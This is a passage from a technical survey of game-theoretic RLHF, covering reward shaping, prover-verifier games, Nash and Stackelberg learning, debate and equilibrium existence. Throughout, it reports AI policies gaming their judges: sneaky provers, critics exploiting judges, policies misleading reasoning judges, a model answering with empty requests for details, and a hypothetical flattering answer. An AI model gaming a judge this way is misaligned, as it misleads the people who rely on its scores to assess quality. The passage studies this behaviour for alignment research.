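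Wu and colleagues fix this by subtracting a multiple of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). If the multiple is large enough, the objective is strongly concave on a whole bounded set of policies, and the number of samples needed for accuracy ε grows like 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee applies to the penalized objective, whose optimum lies closer to the reference policy. It also assumes that the labels are reliable. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) drops that assumption and optimizes SAIL's objective under the worst labeling within a fixed distance of the expected one.

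### The best judge under a KL penalty

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, ICML 2026) derives an explicit solution to the designer's problem when G is the average true utility U of the policy's answers and the judge's scores lie between 0 and a bound B.

In one example, the reference policy gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral answer 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the judge uses these values as its scores and the weight on the KL penalty, β, is 1, the trained policy gives the neutral answer 23% of the time, for an average utility of 1.23. If the judge instead scores the answers 0 and 3, the neutral share rises to 69% and the average utility to 1.69. Exaggerating the difference helps because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy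 that favors the worse answer.

With more than two answers, the designer has to decide which to promote. The closed form for the policy shows that raising the score of answer y changes average utility at the rate

π(y) · (U(y) − E_π[U]) / β.

This is positive for answers better than the policy's current average and negative for worse ones. The best judge therefore gives B to every answer above a threshold and 0 to those below it. The threshold equals the average utility of the resulting policy.

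Suppose three answers are worth 1, 1.8 and 2, and the reference policy gives them 80%, 15% and 5% of the time. With B = 3 and β = 1, promoting only the best answer gives an average of 1.58. The second answer is worth more than that, so the judge should promote it too, which raises the average to 1.71. With B = 6, promoting both gives 1.84. The second answer is worth less than that, so it now lowers the average, and promoting only the best answer gives 1.96. The second answer's optimal score changes from 3 to 0 because the developer allowed a wider range of scores.

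The best judge differs from the true utility only because the policy's objective includes a KL penalty and the designer's does not. If the designer's objective included the same penalty, truthful scores would be optimal, since the policy would already be maximizing that objective. The shaped judge in effect undoes part of the penalty. With two answers, a weaker penalty would achieve the same result, since a policy trained on truthful scores with β = 1/3 also gives the neutral answer 69% of the time. With more answers and prompts, the method sets a different threshold for each prompt, which a single value of β cannot reproduce.

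Whether to undo the penalty depends on its purpose. If the reference policy is biased, resisting its influence helps users. If the penalty guards against errors in the reward model, shaping weakens that protection. Wang and colleagues rely on B as the safeguard, since divergence from the reference policy is at most proportional to B/β. B also limits the damage from a badly overrated answer, since no answer can score more than B. But an answer that the reward model overrates just enough to pass the threshold gets a large bonus.

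Wang and colleagues applied the method to 8-billion-parameter models during text generation, without retraining them. They used a learned reward model for U, estimated each threshold from ten sampled answers, and replaced the sharp step with a smooth curve. With one decoding method, the average reward on a dataset of Reddit questions rose from 3.26 to 3.40, compared with 3.30 when the threshold was the average reward of the reference policy's samples. The same reward model guided the text and scored it, so they also had GPT-4 compare the answers. On average, GPT-4 rated the shaped method at least as good as the unshaped one in 66.8% of comparisons. This figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would also score above 50%.

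### Order of play in prover-verifier games

A judge that moves first can also make the policy supply evidence for its answers. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a verifier that must answer yes-or-no questions too hard for it to solve alone. A more capable prover sends it a message about each question. Training rewards the verifier for correct answers and the prover for getting a "yes", even when that answer is wrong. A good verifier is complete, meaning that some prover can convince it whenever the answer is yes, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it when the answer is no.

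The outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first and on when the question becomes known. Anil and colleagues examined all eight possible orders, assuming that at least one available verifier is complete and sound.

| Order | Number of orders | Outcome at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits before the prover and before the question is known | 2 | Always complete and sound |
| Both commit at once, before the question is known | 1 | Sometimes complete and sound |
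| Prover commits first, then the verifier, then the question becomes known | 1 | Prover's messages carry no information |
| Verifier knows the question before it commits | 4 | Verifier can ignore the prover |

If the verifier chooses its rule after seeing the question, it can choose "always yes" or "always no", whichever is correct for that question. It then has no incentive to learn to check proofs.

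When the prover commits first, its best strategy is to reveal nothing. Suppose the answer is yes for half the questions. The verifier responds to each message with the probability of yes given that message, and the prover's loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. With uninformative messages, the probability is always 1/2 and the loss is 0.69. Messages that reveal the answer make the loss zero on half the questions but infinite on the other half. Partly informative messages also give an average loss above 0.69, because a drop in the probability raises the loss more than an equal rise lowers it.

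If the verifier commits first, it can adopt a rule that accepts only valid proofs. The prover can then get a "yes" only by sending a valid proof, so it sends one whenever one exists, and the verifier makes no mistakes. Any rule that is not complete and sound leaves the verifier with some loss, so the verifier would do better by switching to one that is. This argument depends on the prover responding to the switch. If both commit at once, there is also an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores all messages and the prover sends noise, since neither gains by changing alone.

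Anil and colleagues did not compute the leader's gradient in their experiments because they thought it would take too much computation. They instead alternated ordinary updates to the verifier and prover, in search of a Nash equilibrium, and then checked whether the verifier remained accurate when the prover could respond to it. In one task, the verifier had to determine the color of a plus sign in an image but could see only the part it chose to look at. After training, they froze the verifier and either trained the prover further or optimized the prover's messages directly. At least 99% of the verifier's "yes" answers were still correct. Under the same attacks, a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover was wrong every time it said "yes".

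*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) extends the theory to several provers and again links valid proof systems to approximate Stackelberg equilibria in which the verifier leads.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested the idea on grade-school math with models from the GPT-4 family. They prompted one prover to play two roles. The helpful role was rewarded for correct and convincing solutions, and the sneaky role for incorrect and convincing ones. They proved that in an idealized version, a verifier-leading equilibrium exists exactly when a complete and sound protocol does. The proof allows the prover to be any deterministic function, and they had no guarantee for neural networks. In practice, they trained a new verifier each round on solutions from earlier provers, then trained the prover against it.

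The verifiers became harder to fool. With a verifier one thousandth the size of the prover, some attacks succeeded until round 4. With a verifier ten times that size, after the initial round no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps. People with 45 seconds per solution also became better at judging the helpful prover's work. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because a prover of similar ability can more easily predict its mistakes. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

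*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates solving a problem from making the solution checkable. One model solves the problem and stays fixed, while a second learns to translate its solution into a form the verifier can check. The translations became easier to follow without reducing accuracy, though the paper leaves human evaluation to future work.

### Who should lead

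Prover-verifier games favor a judge that moves first, whereas Gauthier and colleagues make the policy the leader. The two formulations describe different stages of training. A judge that stays frozen through thousands of policy updates is in effect the leader. If the developer instead retrains the judge to convergence after every small policy update, as in STA-RLHF, the policy leads. Iterative RLHF with costly human labels combines the two. The judge leads within each round, but the policy at the end of the round determines the data used to train the next judge.

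Update speed alone does not determine the outcome. In one of Anil and colleagues' simpler experiments, the verifier took five steps for each prover step, which is closer to a follower's timing, and training still produced a sound protocol. Their argument for verifier-first play requires a verifier that stays reliable after it stops changing, while the prover keeps adapting. A deployed judge must also meet this requirement if people keep searching for answers that fool it.

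Leading also requires the developer to stick with a judge that later data may seem to contradict. In the political example, the shaped judge scores the neutral answer three points higher, but new human comparisons would show a gap of only one point. If the developer refits the judge to those comparisons, the share of neutral answers in the policy's best response falls from 69% back to 23%. A developer who plans to keep retraining the judge on comparisons would therefore need to repeat the shaping after each refit.

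A policy that moves first pursues true quality only under special conditions. A designer who moves first by choosing the judge can aim at quality directly, but needs a way to measure it on answers the policy has not yet written. Kirchner and colleagues could do this because they had an answer key for every problem. With a value judge, the designer has only people's opinions of existing answers and must extrapolate from them to the answers the policy would write under a new judge.

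## Games between policies under a frozen judge

In all the formulations above, the judge is a player. In much of the work known as game-theoretic RLHF, the developer instead fits the judge once, freezes it and has two policies compete for its preference. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes Nash learning from human feedback and the methods derived from it as optimizing win rates under a fixed preference model.

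A frozen judge gives the policies a fixed objective, and the developer can test the judge before any policy optimizes against it. Freezing also prevents a policy from gaining by influencing how the judge is retrained.

### Preferences that no score can represent

Suppose three equally large groups of people rank three answers. The first group ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Each person's ranking is consistent, yet two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward model cannot match all three majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

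The reward model that developers get instead depends on which pairs they collect. If they collect equal numbers of all three pairs, it gives every answer the same score. If they collect only A-B and B-C pairs, it scores A log 2 above B and B log 2 above C, so it predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only 33% do. Without a KL penalty, a policy trained on this second reward model writes only A, even though most people prefer C.

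Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, a judge that reads two answers and returns the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a random person prefers the first. Averaging over the answers of two policies gives P(π ≻ π′), the rate at which π wins. The goal is to solve

max over π, min over π′: P(π ≻ π′).

One policy's wins are the other's losses, and both have the same options, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any rival.

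Suppose the policy writes A, B and C from the cycle with probabilities a, b and c. A rival that always writes A beats it with probability a/2 + 2b/3 + c/3 = 1/2 + (b − c)/6. The probability is 1/2 + (c − a)/6 for a rival that always writes B and 1/2 + (a − b)/6 for one that always writes C. The terms added to 1/2 sum to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and the corresponding rival wins more than half the time. The only policy that no rival can beat more than half the time is therefore a = b = c = 1/3. For example, a policy that writes A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each loses 54% of the time to a rival that always writes C.

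Munos and colleagues think such mixtures reflect divided opinion better. Suppose 34% of people hold the ranking A, B, C and 33% hold each of the other two. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each pair now scores A slightly higher than B and C, so its optimal policy always outputs A. The Nash policy hardly changes, and outputs A 34% of the time, B 32% and C 34%.

Win rate and average score can favor different policies even when a reward model fits people's preferences perfectly. In an example from the paper, three answers have true scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69. A policy that gives the worst answer two thirds of the time and the best one third of the time has an average score of 0.73. A policy that always gives the middle answer averages 0.69 but wins 50.5% of comparisons with the first policy. Always giving the best answer would beat both policies on both measures, so the measures disagree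 only if a constraint or a KL penalty rules that out.

### Why the KL penalty makes the equilibrium unique

Without a penalty, the game can have many equilibria. If people are evenly split between two answers, for instance, every mixture of them is one. Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player:

P(π ≻ π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, whatever the preferences. The game is symmetric, so any equilibrium policy is also a best response to a copy of itself. Suppose two different policies, π₁ and π₂, both had this property. Then π₁ could not raise its payoff against its copy by moving slightly toward π₂, and π₂ could not gain by moving toward π₁. But if we add the rates at which the two payoffs change, the preference terms cancel, because each comparison that one policy wins is one that the other loses. The penalties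 leave

β · (KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁)),

which is positive when the policies differ. At least one of them could therefore improve, which contradicts the assumption.

Against a fixed rival, this is an ordinary RLHF problem in which an answer's score is its win rate against that rival. The usual closed form applies, and at equilibrium the rival is the policy itself:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π\*)/β) / Z.

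*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as a quantal response equilibrium, an older concept from economics for players who choose better options more often but not always. In the cycle with three equal groups, suppose the reference policy writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, and β is 0.1. The equilibrium policy writes A 63% of the time, C 30% and B 7%. C's share rises because it beats A, the most common answer, and B's share falls because it loses to A.

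Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, an algorithm that trains the policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy. If training can set the probability of every answer separately, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). This bound does not cover neural networks. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.01 only after about 80,000 steps.

Munos and colleagues also tested a neural version on summarization, with the language model PaLM 2 comparing the summaries. The best of six blends gave the reference policy a weight of 12.5%, and its policy beat a standard RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. A policy trained only against itself won 48.9% of comparisons with the RLHF policy, and one trained only against the initial model won 14.8%. They caution that these results do not establish that Nash learning is better, because the reward model used to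 train the RLHF policy may have been better or worse than the preference model. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) later pursued the same kind of equilibrium, again with a fixed preference function.

Munos and colleagues also give a reason not to retrain the judge. An earlier argument for retraining was that the best-fitting reward model changes with the answers it is fitted to. In the cycle, A-B and B-C pairs produce a reward model that ranks A first, while B-C and C-A pairs produce one that ranks B first. A preference model can represent all three majorities at once. With unlimited data and enough capacity, its prediction for a pair does not depend on which policy wrote the answers. But this holds only for pairs that the data cover, and Munos and colleagues concede that a real preference model is less accurate where data are sparse. Optimization can still push the policy toward answers that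 the data cover poorly.

### A leader that answers and a follower that revises

A policy that picks among three answers at random may be unsuitable where users need consistency. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, have the players move in sequence instead. A leader writes an answer y, a follower reads it and writes a revision y′, and the frozen judge compares the two. With π for the leader and ω for the follower, the problem is

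max over π, min over ω: E[P(y ≻ y′) + τ_F · KL(ω ‖ ω_ref)] − τ_L · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where τ_L and τ_F set the strength of each player's KL penalty. Both players are policies. In the Stackelberg games of the previous two sections, either the leader or the follower was the judge, but here the judge only supplies P.

The follower sees the leader's actual answer, whereas in a standard Stackelberg game it would see only the leader's strategy. The leader therefore gains nothing by randomizing. In the cycle without penalties, the follower replies to A with C, to B with A and to C with B. Each of the leader's answers then wins only among people who rank it first, so the leader always writes the largest group's favorite, which is A under the 34-33-33 split. If one person in a hundred moves from the first group to the second, the leader switches entirely to B. The leader is therefore as sensitive to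 small changes in the population as a policy trained on a reward model, a weakness that the Nash mixture avoids.

The follower is useful when a user can ask again. Suppose the groups are equal, the first answer is random and the user wants A. Two independent samples from the Nash policy include A 56% of the time, while an answer and one revision by the follower include it 67% of the time. Three independent samples include A 70% of the time, while an answer and two revisions always include it. The follower does better because it moves through the cycle without repeating an answer.

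Pásztor and colleagues prove that, with finite sets of prompts and answers, the problem has a unique solution for any preference model if both penalty weights are positive and the reference policy gives every answer a positive probability. They solve the follower's problem first. Once the leader has written y, the follower faces an ordinary KL-penalized problem in which a revision y′ scores P(y′ ≻ y). The follower's best response has the usual closed form and does not depend on how often the leader writes y. Each of the leader's possible answers therefore has a fixed score, its average win rate against the follower's best response, and the same closed form gives the leader's policy.

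StackelbergGDA updates both policies together but takes steps κ times larger for the follower, so the follower adapts faster. In the practical version, a single language model plays both roles under different prompts, and κ is the weight on the follower's loss. The leader's update needs no steering term because the follower's best response depends on the answer it is given, not on the leader's policy. General results on two-timescale updates guarantee convergence only for the average of the policies over training, and they don't cover neural networks.

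For their smaller experiments, Pásztor and colleagues built the judge from five reward models, one each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The judge's preference for one answer over another is the share of the five models that score the first at least as high as the second. For 57% of prompts, the judge's majority preferences among 20 answers contained a cycle. Some of these cycles may come from errors in the reward models rather than real disagreement among people.

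The same judge then compared the trained policies, all based on Qwen2.5 models.

| Model size (parameters) | Leader's win rate against Nash-MD | Follower's win rate against Nash-MD | Follower's win rate against its leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 50.3% | 59.4% | 60.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 51.1% | 68.7% |
| 3 billion | 36.2% | 49.3% | 68.8% |

In the larger models, the follower no longer had an advantage over Nash-MD, even though it had a draft to revise. The leader clearly lost to Nash-MD, which also answers without a draft. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that tuning κ would narrow the gap at 1.5 billion parameters, and they note that the 3-billion-parameter leader was still improving when training stopped.

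Training in revision taught the follower a skill that transfers to another policy's answers. At 0.5 billion parameters, the judge preferred the follower's revisions of Nash-MD's answers to the originals 60% of the time. It preferred the untrained base model's revisions of the same answers only 36% of the time.

The largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a 70-billion-parameter judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. A DPO model trained from the same starting model reached 33.4%. Without the length adjustment, the DPO model scored 40.2% and the follower 34.5%. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, the follower scored 61.9%, below the starting model's 67.5%. Pásztor and colleagues did not train a Nash policy at this size.

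### Debate before a weaker judge

In debate, a second copy of the policy points out flaws that the judge would have to find by itself in Nash and Stackelberg learning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both a solver, which answered a math problem, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker judge, frozen throughout, read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remainder. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Kenton and colleagues used an answer key only for measurement.

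They argue that debate is more likely to work than retraining the judge as models grow more capable, because debate uses the policy's own capabilities to help the judge. They did not compare debate with a retrained judge.

They measure reward hacking as a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts carry no information and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the 25 incorrect ones. The MCC is then 0.58. If the judge later accepts 74 correct and 22 incorrect solutions, the solver's reward rises from 80% to 96% while the MCC falls to 0.24. The judge's accuracy changes much less, from 85% to 77%, because most solutions are correct, so a judge that accepts nearly everything is usually right.

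When the solver trained alone against the judge, its reward rose, the MCC declined steadily, and the solver's accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Solver alone, frozen judge | 72.6% |
| Solver and critic, frozen judge | 74.7% |
| Rewards from the answer key | 77.3% |

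Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the frozen judge and the answer key. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, since a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. But part of the delay in hacking may come from slower training, because the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch trained the solver's solutions.

The critic also exploited the judge. In early runs its critiques grew long and it won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training without such restrictions. The critic stopped conceding correct solutions, even when prompted to confirm them, because its reward came only from votes against the solver. When they made the judge much weaker by removing its reasoning and limiting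 its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, adding a rebuttal from the solver raised accuracy to nearly that of the ordinary debate with the standard judge.

One of their negative results is relevant to Nash learning. They showed the judge two solutions from the same policy and rewarded the one it preferred, which is close to training a policy only against itself. The policy hacked this judge faster than it hacked a judge that assessed one solution at a time, because the comparing judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. The experiment was preliminary, but it suggests that comparing answers does not by itself make a judge harder to exploit.

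Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that math is a favorable domain. In math, a critic can point to a wrong step. On subjective questions, such as those a value judge faces, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

### Judges that reason before they score

Another way to strengthen a frozen judge is to let it reason at length before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general instructions that have no answer key. They used gpt-oss-120b, a 120-billion-parameter model, as the gold-standard judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. The smaller judges then supplied the rewards used to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some smaller judges gave a score directly, while others first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning.

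Policies trained on any judge that scored directly reached high scores from that judge, but their scores from the gold-standard judge eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the decline, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. Policies trained on reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept improving on the gold-standard judge's scores, slowly at first and then rapidly after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

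Agreement with the gold-standard judge on a fixed set of answers did not predict this difference. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored directly, using written criteria from the gold-standard judge, reached 89.7, yet policies still hacked it. Policies also hacked reasoning judges that had not imitated the gold-standard judge's reasoning. Judges that learned from shorter reasoning generally produced weaker policies.

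Liu and colleagues found that the policies trained with reasoning judges earned their high scores by misleading the judges, including the gold-standard judge, so the rising scores were not evidence of better answers. Kenton and colleagues could detect hacking because they had an answer key, but Liu and colleagues used the gold-standard judge as ground truth, and the policies could exploit its errors too.

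### What the equilibria guarantee

Without a KL penalty, no rival beats the Nash equilibrium policy more than half the time according to the frozen judge. If the judge's preference probabilities are within ε of people's true ones for every pair of answers, the equilibrium policy also wins at least 1/2 − ε of real comparisons against any rival. With an ε of 0.05, for example, no rival beats it more than 55% of the time. But this bound on the judge's error has to hold for every answer that either policy could write, including answers unlike anything in the judge's training data.

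We can add a fourth answer, D, which flatters the user, to the three-way cycle. People prefer each of the other answers to D 90% of the time, but the judge predicts that D beats each of them 60% of the time. The Nash policy and the Stackelberg leader then write only D, and the follower can do no better than repeat it. Both equilibria are optimal under the judge's predictions but not under people's preferences. A competing policy does not expose the judge's mistake, because the same judge decides who wins. In debate, a critic could point out the flattery, but this would help only if the judge gave the criticism enough weight.

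A similar failure occurred in one of Pásztor and colleagues' runs. Two of the five reward models in their judge favored short and simple answers. With κ set to 1, the 1.5-billion-parameter model beat its starting version in 85% of comparisons, the highest rate among the five values of κ they tried. It did so by replying to every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details.

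## Whether these games have an equilibrium

A guarantee about equilibrium play is useless if the game has no equilibrium. Most of the games above have one when the players choose probability distributions over answers and tables of scores. But developers train neural networks, so the players choose network weights instead, and the same game can then have no equilibrium.

### Two answers and one deduction

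Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The policy writes one of them, and the judge deducts a point from one of them. The policy scores 0 if the judge deducts from the answer it wrote and 1 otherwise. The judge's payoff is minus the policy's score. As in the earlier game with two flaws, the player that moves second wins unless both can randomize.

The game has no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which neither player randomizes. If the policy writes A and the judge deducts from A, the policy gains by switching to B. The judge then gains by deducting from B instead, which gives the policy a reason to return to A, and the judge then gains by deducting from A again. This cycle passes through all four pairs of choices, so in every pair one player gains by changing.

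Now let the policy write A with probability p and the judge deduct from A with probability q. The policy's average score is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

At q = 1/2 this expression equals 1/2 for every p, and at p = 1/2 it equals 1/2 for every q. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so p = q = 1/2 is an equilibrium.

In RLHF, neither player needs to randomize between strategies. The policy is already a probability distribution over answers. Instead of tossing a fair coin to decide which of two answers loses a full point, the judge can deduct half a point from each, which has the same effect on the policy's average score.

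### The minimax theorems

In 1928, John von Neumann proved that when each player in a zero-sum game has finitely many options and can mix them, there is an average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can keep that player from exceeding, whoever moves first.

Maurice Sion extended the result to continuous choices in 1958. His theorem requires each player's set of choices to be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members, and at least one of the two sets to be compact. The maximizing player's choices that achieve a given payoff or better must also form a convex set, as must the minimizing player's choices that keep the payoff at or below a given level. If the payoff is also continuous, the order of moves makes no difference, and a saddle point exists if both sets are compact.

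The theorem's condition on the payoff matters even when both strategy sets are convex and compact. Suppose the policy picks an answer length x between 0 and 1, the judge predicts it as y in the same range, and the policy's payoff is the squared error (x − y)². The policy gets 0 if it commits first, because the judge can then predict x exactly, but 1/4 if the judge commits first, because the judge's best prediction is 1/2. The theorem does not apply because, against a prediction of 1/2, lengths 0 and 1 each earn the policy 1/4 but their average earns 0.

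Sion's conditions hold for the APO game between a policy and a judge if the policy chooses a whole distribution over answers and the judge chooses a whole table of scores. The objective is a difference of average scores, so it is linear in each player's choice, and the two KL limits define convex sets. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible answers, so the distributions over them form a compact set. Scores could grow without bound, but fixing one answer's score at zero prevents this if comparisons link all the answers and people are never unanimous. A saddle point then exists if the KL limits are "at most" rather than "less than".

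Swapping max and min under pessimism relies on the same kind of theorem. Pásztor and colleagues say that Nash learning under a frozen judge has a unique equilibrium because the objective is concave in one policy and convex in the other.

In iterative RLHF, one player's gain need not be the other's loss, so minimax theorems do not cover it. Glicksberg's 1952 theorem covers such games and guarantees a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies if the players' sets of options are compact and their payoffs continuous. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applies the theorem to a judge that checks the steps of mathematical solutions. A generator rewrites correct steps and earns 1 for an error the judge accepts, 0 for an error the judge catches, and −1 for a step that is still correct. The judge earns 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Both players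 choose distributions over finitely many options, so an equilibrium exists.

Juneja and colleagues also argue that KL penalties make this equilibrium unique, because they make each player's objective strongly concave in its own distribution. That inference is valid for zero-sum games but not for games in general. Suppose there are two writing styles. The policy earns 1 for using the style the judge expects, and the judge earns 1 for expecting the style the policy uses. Each player also incurs a KL penalty of strength 0.25 for moving away from even odds. This game has three equilibria: both players put 98% probability on the first style, both put 98% on the second, or both stay at even odds. The generator and the judge have more opposed interests than these two players, so their equilibrium may still be unique, but this does not follow from the KL penalties alone.

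### From distributions to network weights

The average of two probability distributions is another distribution, but averaging two networks' weights does not average their behavior, so a game played over weights may have no equilibrium. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) give a simple example of a game without one in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* One player picks x to minimize sin(x + y), and the other picks y to maximize it. At an equilibrium, the slope must be zero for both players, which happens only where the sine is 1 or −1. But the minimizing player can lower a value of 1 by changing x, and the maximizing player can raise a value of −1 by changing y. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium, not even a local one.

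The minimizing player can still guarantee an average of 0 by mixing. If it picks x = 0 or x = π with equal probability, the two sines cancel for every y. Playing the average of the two parameters, x = π/2, does not guarantee this, because the other player can pick y = 0 and raise the sine to 1.

For neural networks, mixing means storing several networks and picking one at random for each prompt. Jin and colleagues prove that finitely many networks can come as close as desired to a mixed equilibrium. However, their proof requires a number of networks proportional to the opponent's parameter count, so the bound is impractical against a judge with a billion parameters. Juneja and colleagues similarly warn that their theorem gives an equilibrium in distributions, which does not imply that any single setting of the weights achieves it.

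Very wide networks can avoid the problem. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, study games whose loss is convex in one network's outputs and concave in the other's, though not in their weights. A wide enough network can produce any outputs on a fixed training set, so choosing its weights amounts to choosing its outputs freely. For two-layer networks with random initial weights, they prove that an approximate Nash equilibrium exists with high probability, meaning a pair of networks where neither player can gain more than a chosen small amount by changing only its own weights. The required width grows like n³/d for n training examples with d-dimensional inputs. With 100,000 examples and 4,096-dimensional inputs, that is about 240 billion hidden units, ignoring constants. The theorem also requires each player's own part of the loss to be strongly convex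 in its outputs.

### Adversarial networks without a Nash equilibrium

A generative adversarial network has a Nash equilibrium if the generator can reproduce the data exactly, in which case the discriminator can be constant. In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) study the case where the generator cannot reproduce the data exactly. This case is common because developers often restrict the generator to stabilize training.

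The example uses data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ above 1. In one dimension, the generator multiplies standard normal noise by a weight w of at most 1 and adds a shift u, so its samples are always less spread out than the data.

Suppose σ is 2 and the generator uses w = 1 and u = 0. Far from zero, real data are more common than generated samples. The best discriminator therefore gives an input at 0 a 33% chance of being real and an input at 3 a 94% chance. If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator can lower its loss by shifting its samples away from zero, and a larger shift always lowers it further. This shift changes the best discriminator, and the generator can then lower its loss by moving again. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that the generator can always lower its loss by moving, whatever the permitted w and u. Against the best discriminator, the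 generator's loss is strictly concave in u, so it has no minimum. They prove similar results for two versions of the game that use Wasserstein distances.

A generator that moves first still has a best choice. In one of the Wasserstein versions, the squared distance from the data is proportional to u² + (2 − w)², which is smallest, among the allowed settings, at w = 1 and u = 0. The game also has a mixed equilibrium. A generator that used w = 1 and drew u at random from a normal distribution with variance 3 would reproduce the data exactly. The game has no pure equilibrium because no single setting of w and u can produce that mixture.

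Under the opposite restriction, where the data are less spread out than anything the generator can produce, the Wasserstein versions do have a Nash equilibrium. The best discriminator then gives higher scores to inputs near the center, so the generator can't do better by changing its output.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained image generators with three standard methods on two datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of faces, for 200,000 generator steps each. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000 more steps. At a Nash equilibrium, this extra training could not have lowered the generator's loss. Instead, the loss fell quickly in all six runs, and the images got worse. A language model trained against a discriminator could get worse in the same way if its developer freezes the discriminator and keeps training the model, since a judge that works during joint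 training may work only because it keeps changing.

Farnia and Ozdaglar then let the discriminator readjust after each generator step, with a penalty that grew with the squared distance from its trained state. An infinite penalty corresponds to Nash play, and a zero penalty to Stackelberg play with the generator as leader. At an intermediate penalty, the loss and the images stayed nearly the same in five of the six runs. They call a generator-discriminator pair that is stable in this sense a proximal equilibrium.

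### Local minimax points

Jin and colleagues argue that Nash equilibrium is the wrong target for games like these, because the discriminator responds to the generator. A Stackelberg equilibrium reflects that order but is generally intractable to find, so they define a local version of it. Let one player choose x to minimize f(x, y) and the other respond with y to maximize it. The pair (x\*, y\*) is a local minimax point if two conditions hold:

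- y\* is a local maximum of f(x\*, y);
- x\* is a local minimum of the payoff that results when the second player re-optimizes y within a distance ε of y\*, for every sufficiently small ε.

They illustrate the definition with f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y² at the point (0, 0). We can read x as a change in the policy's style, y as the judge's adjustment, and f as the policy's loss. If the judge stays at 0, a change of x = 0.2 lowers the loss to −0.04, so (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium. But the judge's best response to x = 0.2 is y = 0.5, which raises the loss to 0.21. For any x, the judge's best response makes the loss 5.25x², so a policy that accounts for the response stays at 0.

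Every local Nash equilibrium is also a local minimax point, but local minimax points can also fail to exist. One obstacle can be seen in the function 0.2xy − cos(y), with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. The best x for a leader minimizing this payoff is 0, because the follower answers a positive x with y near π and a negative x with y near −π, and either response raises the payoff. At x = 0 and y = π, however, the slope in x is about 0.63 rather than zero. The leader stays at 0 only because the follower could jump to a distant response, and a local definition excludes such jumps.

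Jin and colleagues prove that the leader's global solution is also a local minimax point if, for every x, all of the follower's local maxima give the same payoff and the payoff is strongly concave in y near each of them.

### When a leader has a best commitment

A Stackelberg equilibrium exists under much weaker conditions than a Nash equilibrium. Jin and colleagues show that a zero-sum game always has one if both sets of choices are compact and the payoff is continuous, even without convexity. The payoff after the follower's best response is then a continuous function of the leader's choice, so it reaches a minimum on the leader's compact set.

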